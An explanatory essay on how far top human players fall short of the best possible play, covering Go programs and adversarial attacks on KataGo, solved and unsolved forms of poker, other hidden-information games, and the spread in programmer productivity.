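AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, was the first to beat top professionals without a handicap. It had four main versions, three of them named after a human opponent or an online alias. The last, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). The approximate ratings below come from a DeepMind chart (2017).

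| Version | Rating | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | about 3100 | Beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in 2015 |
| AlphaGo Lee | about 3700 | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 |
| AlphaGo Master | about 4800 | Beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, 3–0 in 2017 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 5185 | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 |

Regan's *Truth From Zero?* (2017) puts AlphaGo Zero more than 1,500 rating points above the best human players, which implies that they were rated below about 3690. Regan found a similar gap in shogi but a gap of less than 700 points in chess, and attributes the difference to draws. In Go, a win by half a point counts as much as a win by fifty, so a small but reliable advantage can produce a very large rating gap.

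The 1,500 points may well be too many, though. Ke Jie lost every game against Master, and a clean sweep puts no upper limit on the gap between two players. The estimate of AlphaGo Zero's lead over people therefore depends mainly on games between versions of AlphaGo. These programs had similar designs and training, and probably shared some weaknesses. A new version that has learned to exploit those weaknesses will beat the older versions by more than it would beat an unrelated player of their strength.

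### How many stones a professional needs

In July 2026, Shin Jinseo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, received a two-stone handicap in three games against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. According to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), the organisers chose the handicap and time limits to give both sides a roughly equal chance. Shin had five hours per game, then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during Shin's turns.

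Shin lost the first game badly and won the second by 4.5 points. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, two stones are worth about 17 points, and Shin planned to protect that lead. Shin chose a long, well-studied opening sequence that settled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. The same report says that human experts facing a program do best to avoid fights, because a program that starts one has almost certainly already found a good continuation. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that Shin also won the deciding game, by 11.5 points.

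KataGo thus won back about 12 of the 17 points in the second game and about 6 in the third, on a board of 361 points. Even these figures may overstate how much better it played, since a player who is ahead often gives up a few points for safety.

Professionals do worse in fast games. Lantz's *Go Lives* reports that the program FineArt gives two stones to any professional who challenges it on the Fox server, with one minute a move for each side. It wins about 90% of these games, and slightly fewer against the very best players. The games are casual and have no prize money, so some of the professionals may not be trying their hardest. The discussion thread *Have the new AI-inspired patterns influenced the way handicap games are played?* mentions a series in which a professional, Yoonyoung, lost every game to KataGo, taking three stones in most of them, and one in which Choi Cheolhan won with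 two stones.

These results suggest that the best professionals need about two stones in slow games and at least three in fast ones. Three games and some casual play are weak evidence, and Shin also had far more time than the program.

The machines' lead looks much larger in rating points than in handicap stones. AlphaGo Zero's lead of 1,500 points is about two thirds of the rating range from 20 kyu to the top professionals, which is roughly 2,300 points on Ravera's figures. Two or three stones are only about a tenth of the 26 or more that separate a 20-kyu player from the best. KataGo's developer thought in 2020 that it was probably already stronger than AlphaGo Zero, so a weaker program can't explain the difference. If two stones cancel a lead of 1,500 points, each stone is worth about 750 points at this level, four times as much as between strong amateurs. That is possible, since the value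 of a stone also rises fourfold between weak players and strong amateurs, but some of the 1,500 points probably came from rating AlphaGo Zero against other versions of AlphaGo.

Before programs overtook them, professionals guessed that the best of them would need about three stones against a perfect player. If they were right, KataGo has already closed about two stones of that gap. But the guess was probably too low. Professionals had nothing stronger than themselves to judge by, and today's best players, who have studied with programs for years, already seem to need three stones in fast games against programs that are certainly not perfect.

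### Beating KataGo with bad Go

All of these measurements use opponents who try to play well. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) instead trained a second program, the adversary, only to exploit KataGo's weaknesses. It learned by playing thousands of games against frozen copies of KataGo. On the board, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. But it could run KataGo's neural network on any position, so it could predict KataGo's replies when looking ahead instead of assuming good ones. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary began to win.

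The first adversary learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, when the computer rules used in training counted the adversary as ahead. It won 99.9% of its games against a KataGo that played without looking ahead. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

When the researchers repeated the training against the repaired program, the new adversary learned a more serious attack. It leads KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones around a smaller group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence until just before the capture, often until one move before. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

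Letting KataGo search longer helped only a little. The adversary won 97% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a level at which the researchers estimate KataGo is already much stronger than any human. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware.

The adversary is a terrible Go player and loses to amateurs. They beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats everyone else.

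People can learn the adversary's method too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, studied its games and then used the method without a computer's help. In *Human games*, the researchers' collection of these games, Pelrine won 14 of 15 against a customised KataGo, the strongest program then available on the KGS server. Pelrine even won while giving the program nine stones. On the ordinary scale, that would make Pelrine at least nine stones stronger than a program that can give the world's best player two stones. Handicap stones, like ratings, measure strength properly only when players who beat stronger opponents also beat weaker ones.

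### Attempts to repair the weakness

After the attack became known, KataGo's developer used positions with these rings as starting points for a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%. By May 2023 the original adversary almost never won. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the improved network, and it won 47% of games with a slightly different ring.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two others. One was nine rounds of training in which the program trained against the latest adversary, and the adversary then trained against the improved program. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. None of the three defences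 stopped adversaries from beating the program.

| Defence | Positions searched per move | Games won by a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Each defence worked well against attacks the program had already faced. After the nine rounds, for example, the program beat every earlier adversary almost every time. But small changes to the shape of the ring, or to the stones inside it, were enough to fool it again, although people find all the versions about equally easy to deal with. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack without a ring, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot make the recapture it needs, because the rule against repeating a position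 forbids it. This attack won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but did worse against deeper search.

The defences did increase the computing power needed for attacks. One adversary, trained from an early starting point against the program from the nine rounds, won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. More training of this kind might eventually make attacks on KataGo require too much computing power to be practical, but attackers have had the advantage so far. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them.

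### Strong on average, weak in places

KataGo is far stronger than people but misjudges large rings of stones, which a novice can learn to read, probably because it learned mostly by playing itself. Building large rings helped neither side in those games, so few appeared and KataGo could play well without judging them correctly. KataGo's developer has suggested that the network learned to decide whether a group is safe by passing information between neighbouring stones, a shortcut that works for ordinary shapes but fails on large loops. A person can instead follow the ring around and count the empty points next to it. Self-play is a more likely cause than the convolutional design, which the developer suspected, because the vision transformer had the same weakness.

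A rating averages over the positions that come up in normal play. Strong opponents rarely steer the game into positions that KataGo misjudges, but an adversary does so every time. A strategy's *exploitability* is the amount it loses to the opponent best suited to beat it. For a perfect player it is zero, since no opponent can beat perfect play from a fair start. KataGo's exploitability was close to the maximum in 2022, when an opponent that otherwise played badly beat it 97% of the time.

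In ordinary games between strong players, a perfect player could perhaps give KataGo only a few stones, but KataGo can lose even with a nine-stone handicap when a game reaches positions that its training covered poorly. Matches against professionals mostly measure the headroom above a program's normal play, which can be small even when the headroom above its worst play is huge.

### Professionals before and after AlphaGo

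Top human Go players also had more room to improve than it seemed. The essayist Henrik Karlsson describes research in which the quality of professionals' moves stayed almost flat from 1950 to the mid-2010s, so it would have been natural to think that they were close to the limit of what a human brain can do.

Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, studied 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals made between January 2014 and March 2020. For each move, a strong program chose its own move in the same position and then estimated the player's chance of winning after each of the two:

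gap = chance of winning after the program's move − chance of winning after the human's move

If the program's move leads to a 55% chance of winning and the human's to 52%, the gap is three percentage points. The gap averaged 3.5 points over all the moves, but the median was 1.7, so a minority of large mistakes accounted for much of the total. The gap was smallest at the start of the game and near the end, and largest in between, when the players are fighting over groups of stones.

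AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol in March 2016 made little difference to the gap at first. The clear improvement came after October 2017, when the open-source program Leela Zero appeared. Shin and colleagues think this is because AlphaGo's published games showed only its moves. With an open-source program, players could try their own ideas, see how it would answer them and watch its estimate of the position change. Karlsson suspects the number of examples mattered more than any insight into the program's reasoning. The two explanations could both be true, since players who explore many variations also see many examples.

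A program that grades moves against its own choices gives higher scores to people who copy it, so some of the improvement could come from memorised openings. Karlsson cites an estimate by Shin and colleagues that about 40% of the improvement came from moves players could have memorised. The rest came from moves that differed from the program's choice but were still better than before.

Karlsson first wrote that the weakest professionals had become better than the strongest were before AlphaGo, but then withdrew the claim. The claim relied on a graph that showed the average quality of moves and the uncertainty in that average, not how much individual players differed in skill. The studies therefore establish that the typical professional improved, but not how much the best player improved.

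Still, human brains did not change between 2015 and 2020, and professionals in the same country began to play better within about two years of getting stronger programs to learn from. The leading players, who study hardest and have the most to gain, very likely learned something from them too. The best human level of 2015 was therefore very probably limited by knowledge and training, not biology. The two stones Shin Jinseo needed in 2026 thus understate how far programs have moved beyond the players of 2015, who would presumably have needed more.

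## Poker, and games whose best play is known

In poker, players bet on cards their opponents can't see, and the deal decides most single hands. A weak player can therefore beat a professional for a whole evening, which almost never happens in chess or Go. Luck makes gaps in skill look small unless a contest is very long. But poker is unusually useful for studying headroom because researchers have computed almost perfect play for one form of the game and can calculate how far a player is from the best possible play.

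### Luck and the length of a contest

Poker players count their results in big blinds. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. Suppose that one player is better than another by 5 big blinds per 100 hands, written 5 bb/100, and that luck gives the result of a 100-hand session an SD of 100 big blinds. The better player's chance of finishing a contest ahead is

P = Φ(edge × √n / SD)

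Here n is the number of 100-hand sessions in the contest, and Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point x SDs above its average. For one session, x is 0.05 and P is 52%. Over 1,000 sessions, or 100,000 hands, the expected lead grows 1,000 times but the swings from luck grow only about 32 times (the square root of 1,000), so x is 1.58 and P is 94%.

| Hands in the contest | Expected lead (big blinds) | SD of the result | Chance of finishing ahead | Equivalent Elo gap |
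|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 100 | 52% | 14 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 69% | 140 |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 3,162 | 94% | 490 |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 | over 99.9999% | about 2,600 |

The players' skill is the same in every row, but the rating gap between them grows from 14 points to more than 2082, the gap between a chess beginner and the human record. A rating gap in poker means little without a stated number of hands per game.

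### Rating spreads in games of luck and skill

The economists Peter Duersch, Marco Lambrecht and Jörg Oechssler compared games by how widely players' ratings spread. Heidelberg University's *Skat and Poker* (2020) reports that they used more than four million online games of chess, poker and skat, a German card game, and gave the card players Elo-style ratings. They also replaced every other chess result with a coin toss to create a benchmark for a game that is half luck.

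| Game | SD of players' ratings |
|---|---|
| Chess | over 170 |
| Chess with every other result replaced by a coin toss | 45 |
| Poker and skat | at most 30 |

On these figures, a chess player who is one SD better than an opponent scores about 73% per game, while a poker player who is one SD better wins at most 54% of games. The economists estimate that the better poker player has a 75% chance of being ahead after about a hundred games. They rank Go above chess in how much skill matters, and the simple card game Mau-Mau far below poker.

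These SDs can't be read as percentages of skill, because randomising half of the chess results cut the SD by almost three quarters rather than by half. The SD also depends on who plays. In a separate study of online poker, Lambrecht found that ratings were closer together in faster formats and at higher stakes. Fast formats probably leave more to luck because they end after fewer hands. The cards are just as random at high stakes, so the narrower spread there is more likely due to weak players staying away. Ratings were further apart in Omaha, where each player gets four private cards, than in Texas hold'em, where each gets two.

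### Equilibrium play

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. If the players take turns in each seat, someone who follows an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average, whatever the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to choose each option a third of the time.

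KataGo's exploitability was hard to measure because researchers had to train an adversary to find its weaknesses. In a small enough game, they can calculate it:

exploitability = result with equilibrium play on both sides − result against the best possible opponent

Suppose someone plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. The best opponent always plays paper, winning 40% of the games and losing 30%, so the exploitability is a net 0.1 wins per game.

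Poker also requires randomness, because of bluffing. Suppose there are 10 chips in the pot and a player bets 10 more, holding either an unbeatable hand or nothing. An opponent who calls wins 20 chips if the bet is a bluff and loses 10 if it isn't. If a share b of these bets are bluffs, calling gains 20b − 10(1 − b) chips on average. This is zero when b is one third, so the opponent does equally well by calling or folding. The opponent should always fold if the player bluffs less often than that, and always call if the player bluffs more often.

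### Limit hold'em, where the ceiling is known

Heads-up limit hold'em is Texas hold'em for two players with fixed bet sizes. It is the smallest form of poker that people play competitively, with about 3 × 10¹⁴ decision points. In 2015 a team at the University of Alberta announced Cepheus, a program that plays the game almost perfectly. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) gives an extended account.

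Cepheus learned by counterfactual regret minimisation. The program plays against itself, starting with no knowledge of good play. After each round it calculates, for every decision, how much better or worse each action would have done than its current strategy. It adds the difference to a running total for that action, called the action's regret. In the next round, it chooses among the actions with positive regret in proportion to their totals. Over many rounds the strategies approach an equilibrium. Cepheus used a version in which no total can fall below zero, so when an action that looked bad for a long time proves useful, the program tries it again immediately. The computation took 1,579 rounds and 68.5 days on 200 machines.

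The resulting strategy has an exploitability of just under 0.1 bb/100. Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially solved" because a lifetime of play would not be enough to detect such a small flaw. They imagine a person who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands, and always makes the best possible reply to Cepheus. The SD of a single hand is about 5 big blinds, so this person would need an edge of slightly over 0.1 bb/100 to be 95% sure of being ahead at the end.

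People can therefore measure themselves against the best possible play. Visitors to the team's website played more than 3.5 million hands against Cepheus and lost 17 bb/100 on average. To reduce the effect of luck, Bowling and colleagues took the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands, ranked them by their results in half of their hands and measured their losses in the other half. The bottom fifth lost 22.5 bb/100 and the top fifth lost 8.7.

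Top professionals were much closer to the ceiling. An earlier Alberta program, Polaris, narrowly lost to a team of professionals in 2007 and narrowly beat one in 2008. Those two versions of Polaris lose 2.6 and 2.2 bb/100 to Cepheus. If the professionals were about as strong as Polaris, their headroom against an equilibrium player was between 2 and 3 bb/100, about an eighth of the roughly 20 bb/100 spread between them and the bottom fifth of visitors. This estimate is rough, since two players who are equal against each other can lose different amounts to a third, but poker is one of the few cases where headroom and spread are in the same unit.

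Even this small headroom is enough to win most long contests. With an SD of 50 big blinds per 100 hands, a player with an edge of 2.4 big blinds per 100 hands wins about 94% of 100,000-hand contests.

### Programs against professionals in no-limit poker

In no-limit hold'em, players may bet any amount up to all their chips. The two-player version has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, far too many for the method behind Cepheus, so nobody knows what perfect play looks like. The evidence comes from matches against professionals.

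| Program and year of match | Opponents | Hands | Program's win rate (bb/100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack, 2016 | 33 professionals, one at a time | 44,852 | 49 |
| Libratus, 2017 | 4 specialists in two-player poker, one at a time | 120,000 | 14.7 |
| Pluribus, 2019 | 5 professionals at the table, from a pool of 13 | 10,000 | 5 |

At each decision, DeepStack solves the next part of the game instead of looking up a complete strategy stored in advance. A neural network estimates the value of the positions beyond that part. In *DeepStack*, Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) tested it against players from 17 countries. They asked each player to play 3,000 hands, and 11 did.

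Three thousand hands would normally be far too few to judge a player's skill. In 2015 professionals beat a program called Claudico by 9.1 bb/100, which a poker news site called a "huge margin of victory". Even that match's 80,000 hands may not have been enough to rule out luck. Moravčík and colleagues therefore used AIVAT, a technique that estimates how lucky each deal was and subtracts the luck from the result. For example, if a player gets an excellent hand, AIVAT deducts the average value of such a hand. It also adjusts for the program's random choices. This reduced the SD by 85%, which by the square-root rule is as good as playing about 44 times as many hands. With these adjustments, DeepStack had a clear lead over 10 of the 11 players who finished. The other player, who did best against it, lost an estimated 7 bb/100, too little to rule out luck.

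A margin of 49 bb/100 is suspiciously large. Someone who folds every hand loses 75 bb/100, and these professionals lost about two thirds of that. The 11 who finished did better, but still lost 39 bb/100. Prizes went only to the top three, which may have encouraged reckless play. Brown and Sandholm (2017), who built Libratus, also point out that DeepStack's opponents did not specialise in the two-player game.

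Libratus played Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou over 20 days and beat each of them individually. The four players shared $200,000, with larger shares for those who lost less. Libratus played the early betting rounds from a strategy computed in advance for a simplified game, and worked out the later rounds in detail during play. Overnight, it computed replies to the bet sizes that its opponents were using most and that its strategy didn't yet cover, so each weakness they found tended to disappear.

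The probability of such a result by luck alone was 0.0002, which implies an SD of roughly 140 big blinds per 100 hands. If Libratus's true edge was 14.7 bb/100, it would win about 54% of 100-hand sessions against these players, which corresponds to a rating gap of about 30 points. It would almost never lose a contest as long as the actual match, which corresponds to a gap of about 1,500 points. This larger gap is close to AlphaGo Zero's estimated lead over the best Go players, but the comparison depends on how many poker hands are treated as equal to one game of Go.

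Pluribus was the first program to beat top professionals at six-player poker. Facebook AI's *Pluribus first AI to beat pros in 6 player poker* (2019) describes a 12-day match in which AIVAT, a technique that reduces the effect of luck on the results, cut the number of hands needed to measure performance to about a tenth. Computing the program's basic strategy cost less than $150. Darren Elias, one of the players, thought its main strength was mixing its actions at random in the right proportions. He said that people try to do the same, but most can't do it consistently.

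In a second test, one professional at a time played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. Elias lost 4.0 bb/100 and Chris Ferguson lost 2.5. Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best in the world at this form of poker, lost 0.5 with a standard error of 1.0, so he may have been as good as Pluribus or slightly better. The match shows that Pluribus was better than most elite professionals, but it is weak evidence of headroom above the best one.

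Moravčík and colleagues report that professionals consider 5 bb/100 a sizable margin. Noam Brown, who helped create Pluribus, told Science News' *Artificial intelligence has now pretty much conquered poker* that its win rate was about what elite professionals hope to achieve against weaker players. Elite professionals presumably win by less against each other. Libratus beat specialists by about three times as much as a strong player hopes to win from a weak one. Pluribus's win rate is harder to compare, because a strong player at a table of six can profit from five people's mistakes.

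### Newer results in other games with hidden information

Machines have since passed the best people in several games where the players can't see everything. In Fog of War chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to, and win by capturing the king. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) presents Obscuro, a program that plays it on ordinary consumer hardware. Obscuro won 97 of 100 games against people of varied strength and beat the top-ranked player 16–4. The 16–4 score corresponds to a lead of 241 rating points, though with only 20 games the true lead could be from about 45 to 490.

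Hidden information adds luck to Fog of War chess, much as dice or cards do in other games. Zhang and Sandholm point out that even an equilibrium player would occasionally lose to someone who moved at random, because an unseen queen can attack the king early in the game. Obscuro won all 1,000 of its games against a random opponent, so such losses must be rare, but they still limit how high a player's rating can go, however well the player thinks.

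More thinking time also helps Obscuro less and less. Doubling its time per move from a sixteenth of a second to an eighth added about 45 rating points, while doubling it from 8 seconds to 16 added about 16 points. Play may be approaching the ceiling, or more search of the same kind may stop helping. The test can't show which, because the program was playing copies of itself.

Stratego is a board game in which players can't see the ranks of each other's pieces. DeepMind (2022) reported that its program DeepNash had reached the all-time top three on the game's largest online platform. In *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) reported reaching a "vastly superhuman level" for a few thousand dollars. Earlier projects had spent millions without matching the best humans.

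Generals.io is a fast online game in which two players expand their armies across a mostly hidden map, each trying to capture the other's base. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program for seven days on four graphics processors. The program was first in the official ranking for ten weeks in a row. It also beat the player the community regards as the best ever by 189 games to 67, and another leading player by 32 to 18. These scores imply leads of about 180 and 100 Elo points.

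Yet the program also lost about 12% of its games to people rated below 80, though the best players are rated above 100. Stockfish would never lose that often to club players. These opponents may have found weaknesses in the program, but some of the losses are presumably bad luck, such as a wrong guess about where the enemy base is. In games like this, a program can be clearly superhuman and still lose often, and the losses alone don't show how much better it could become.

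### Not losing, and winning as much as possible

Poker, like checkers, has one ceiling for not losing and another for winning as much as possible. Equilibrium play reaches the first, but it can win far less than possible from a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the equilibrium strategy breaks even against someone who always plays rock, while always playing paper would win every game.

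An equilibrium poker player does better than this, because many poker mistakes lose money to any sensible opponent. But it still wins less than half of the available money. Bowling and colleagues calculated how much older programs lose to Cepheus and how much each would lose to the opponent best suited to beat it.

| Limit hold'em program | Loss to Cepheus (bb/100) | Loss to the best possible opponent (bb/100) |
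|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 2.7 | 29.8 |
| Polaris 2008 | 2.2 | 23.5 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 1.9 | 44.1 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 0.8 | 10.6 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 0.9 | 3.7 |

In the first four rows, the best opponent wins 10 to 23 times as much as Cepheus does. The 2009 program did better against Cepheus than the 2008 one, although it was almost twice as exploitable. Its makers had solved the game in separate pieces, which allowed much finer detail but gave no guarantee about the whole. Matches between good players would not have revealed how exploitable it was.

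The difference is more extreme in no-limit poker. Moravčík and colleagues tested leading programs from 2014 and 2016 with a method that used each program's exact probabilities to choose replies against it. The method won at least 330 bb/100 from every program, more than four times what they would have lost by folding every hand. Yet in the 2016 computer championship, the winner beat the next two programs by only 1.2 and 2.4 bb/100. The same method lost heavily to DeepStack, so DeepStack is probably much harder to exploit, although KataGo also looked safe until somebody trained a program to attack it.

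A program would have to infer a human opponent's probabilities from play, and each hand reveals little. Trying to exploit an opponent is also risky. Brown and Sandholm explain that a player who departs from equilibrium to punish someone's mistakes becomes exploitable too, and a clever opponent could fake a weakness and then change strategy. For that reason Libratus mostly did not try to exploit its opponents, and Pluribus did not adapt to them at all. Their win rates therefore show how much professionals lose to programs that aim mainly to play soundly. A program that learned to exploit its opponents' mistakes, as Leela's odds versions have learned to exploit typical human mistakes in chess, might win considerably more.

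With three or more players, playing an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees against losing. Facebook AI illustrates this with a game in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Spacing the players evenly is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many evenly spaced arrangements. If each player follows a different one, they can end up next to each other, even though each has played an equilibrium strategy. No known strategy guarantees against losing in six-player poker, and Facebook AI aimed only to beat people in the long run.

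### Checkers and Marion Tinsley

Checkers has a large spread and very little headroom. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta solved it in 2007 by showing that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. According to the University of Alberta's *Poker playing program knows when to fold em* (2015), limit hold'em has fewer possible situations than checkers, but the hidden cards make it much harder to solve.

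Marion Tinsley, the longtime world checkers champion, lost only a handful of games in several decades of play and would have beaten a beginner almost every time. Regan's bound on rating gaps, from the discussion of draws in chess, gives an idea of how much better a perfect player could have been. If Tinsley could draw nine games in ten against any opponent, nobody could be rated more than about 35 points higher. If Tinsley could draw only half, the limit would be 191 points.

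Tinsley's record doesn't establish which of these is closer, because most of his opponents were people, who could fail to punish a mistake. But a player who often made losing mistakes would probably have lost more than a handful of games to strong opponents over so many years, so Tinsley was probably close to the ceiling for not losing.

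## Programmers: how large the differences are and how much better code can get

Few programmers have ratings, so researchers usually compare them by giving several people the same task and timing them. The popular claim that the best programmers are ten times as productive as others comes largely from one such experiment. It had twelve participants and was meant to compare two ways of using a computer.

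### The experiment behind the "ten times" programmer

In the 1960s, employers were deciding whether to let programmers work at terminals connected directly to a shared computer (online) or have them hand in each job and wait for the result (offline). Sackman, Erikson and Grant compared the two in *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* (1968). Twelve programmers, averaging seven years' experience, each wrote two programs. One program, Algebra, calculated the value of equations typed in at a terminal, and the other, Maze, found the only path through a 20-by-20 grid. Each person debugged one program online and the other offline, waiting two hours for the result of each offline run. Debugging time ran from when the program first compiled without serious errors until it passed a standard set of tests.

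People debugged faster online, but the differences between individuals attracted more attention. The slowest person took 170 hours to debug Algebra and the fastest took 6, a ratio of 28 to 1. Sackman and colleagues were concerned mainly with the slowest programmers, and suggested that employers could save a great deal by weeding out poor performers. A panellist quoted the figures at a NATO conference on software engineering in October 1968, and trade magazines and textbooks then repeated them for years.

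In *Programmer Variability* (1981), Dickey checked the original data for the two people. The one who took 170 hours had worked offline in machine language, while the one who took 6 hours had worked online in a high-level language. The recorded hours also included time spent waiting for offline runs. The ratio therefore reflected differences in tools as well as differences between people. After separating out the effects of the system, the language and people's experience with the system, Dickey found a ratio of about 5 to 1.

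Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, made milder corrections. Comparing only people who worked under the same conditions cuts the ratio to 14 to 1, and leaving out the three who used machine-level languages cuts it to 9.5 to 1. "Ten times" is therefore roughly right, but it always compared the best person with the worst, not with the average.

Prechelt also proposed a better measure, the median time of the slowest quarter of programmers divided by the median time of the fastest quarter. The table shows this ratio for the 1968 data, both for quarters and for the slower and faster halves.

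| Task | Slowest to fastest, as published | Slowest to fastest, same conditions | Slowest to fastest quarter | Slower to faster half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding Algebra | 16 | 12.6 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Coding Maze | 25 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 7.2 |
| Debugging Algebra | 28 | 14.2 | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| Debugging Maze | 26 | 12.5 | 4.2 | 2.4 |

These figures are still rough because each group had only six people, so a quarter of a group is one and a half people. Prechelt therefore collected working times from other experiments, covering 614 people and 61 tasks. The slowest quarter typically took two to three times as long as the fastest quarter. The ratio was higher when people had to write a program than when they had to understand or change one, and in two groups it was above 10. Most of these people were students. In many of the experiments, people could finish sooner by handing in worse work, so the times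 don't measure skill alone.

### Why best-to-worst ratios mislead

The more people take part, the larger the gap between the best and the worst is likely to be, even if the population stays the same, because each added participant might be slower than all the others.

Working times roughly follow a *lognormal* distribution, which means that their logarithms form a bell curve. Suppose that the SD of this curve is 0.5. Someone one SD slower than the median then takes e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as long. If the slowest and fastest people in a group are r SDs apart, the ratio of their times is

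ratio = e^(0.5 × r)

In a group of 12, r averages 3.26, which gives a ratio of about 5. In a group of 1,000, r averages 6.48, which gives a ratio of about 26.

| People tested | Best to worst | Best to median |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 |
| 100 | 12 to 1 | 3.5 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 26 to 1 | 5.1 to 1 |
| 10,000 | 47 to 1 | 6.9 to 1 |

The median programmer in the fastest quarter stays about 3.2 times as fast as the median programmer in the slowest quarter throughout. A claim that some programmers are 5 or 50 times as fast as others therefore means little without the number of people tested.

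Percentiles are safer, but they are easy to read backwards. *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022) discusses a later experiment by Prechelt in which people programming in Java took between 3.8 and 63 hours, a ratio of 17 to 1. The ratio between the slower and faster halves was only 2.55. The 90th percentile was 3.7 times the median, from which *Vignettes* concludes that good programmers are about four times as productive as average ones. But the 90th percentile of working time belongs to a slow programmer, so the 3.7 measures how far slow programmers fall behind the median. The median must have been between 7.25 and 18.5 hours, so the fastest person was at most about five times as fast as the median.

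### Good programmers and good days

A single timed task can't show whether someone is a fast programmer or just had a good day. *The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity* (Nichols, 2020) uses data from a training course in which 494 people, mostly professionals, each wrote the same ten small programs in C. On a single program, the slowest person took up to 55 times as long as the fastest. Over the whole course, the ratio was about 17 to 1, and half the programmers were within a factor of two of each other. A typical programmer was among the fastest quarter on some programs and among the slowest on others.

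Jørgensen reanalysed the same data in *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions* (2023). A lognormal curve fitted best for nine of the ten programs. The variance of the logarithms (the square of their SD) was 0.22 between people and 0.13 within the same person from program to program. Variation within the same person makes up 37% of the total, while Nichols puts it at about half.

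These two variances can reproduce most of the famous ratios. Together they give an SD of 0.59. With that value in place of 0.5, the formula above predicts a best-to-worst ratio of about 36 to 1 for 494 people on one program. The largest ratios that Nichols mentions are 55 and 21. Lasting differences between people have an SD of 0.47, which predicts about 17 to 1, almost exactly what Nichols found over the whole course, where good and bad days largely cancel out. So a separate class of exceptional programmers isn't needed to explain the extreme ratios.

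| Based on the SDs above | Single program | Lasting skill |
|---|---|---|
| Best quarter to worst quarter | 3.9 to 1 | 2.9 to 1 |
| Best to worst of 494 people | 36 to 1 | 17 to 1 |
| Best of 494 people to median | 6 to 1 | 4 to 1 |

If the bell curve still fit at the extremes, only about one programmer in two million would be ten times as fast as the median. Nobody has tested enough programmers to know whether it does.

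Nichols and Jørgensen emphasise opposite ends of the same data. Nichols says that most of the spread comes from a few very slow performances, while Jørgensen points to a long tail of very productive people and concludes that employers should try hard to find them. Both are right, because they use different units. Suppose three people take 2, 4 and 8 hours to do a task. The slowest is furthest from the middle in hours, but in tasks per eight-hour day they complete 4, 2 and 1, so the fastest is furthest from the middle. A lognormal distribution is lopsided in both units and symmetrical only on a logarithmic scale.

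All of these figures leave out people who could not do the task. In another of Jørgensen's data sets, 100 professionals attempted five tasks, and only 15 of them produced an acceptable solution to the hardest. Among those 15, a programmer at the 90th percentile was 1.26 times as productive as one at the 10th. This was the smallest spread in the analysis, even though the task separated the full group more than any other.

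Differences at work may be larger than on short exercises. Jørgensen cites a study of almost 200 programmers who worked on one company's software over 12 years. The top quarter completed 77% of the tasks, which is ten times as many per person as the rest. But not everyone worked on that software full time, so some of the difference comes from hours worked.

### What contest ratings add

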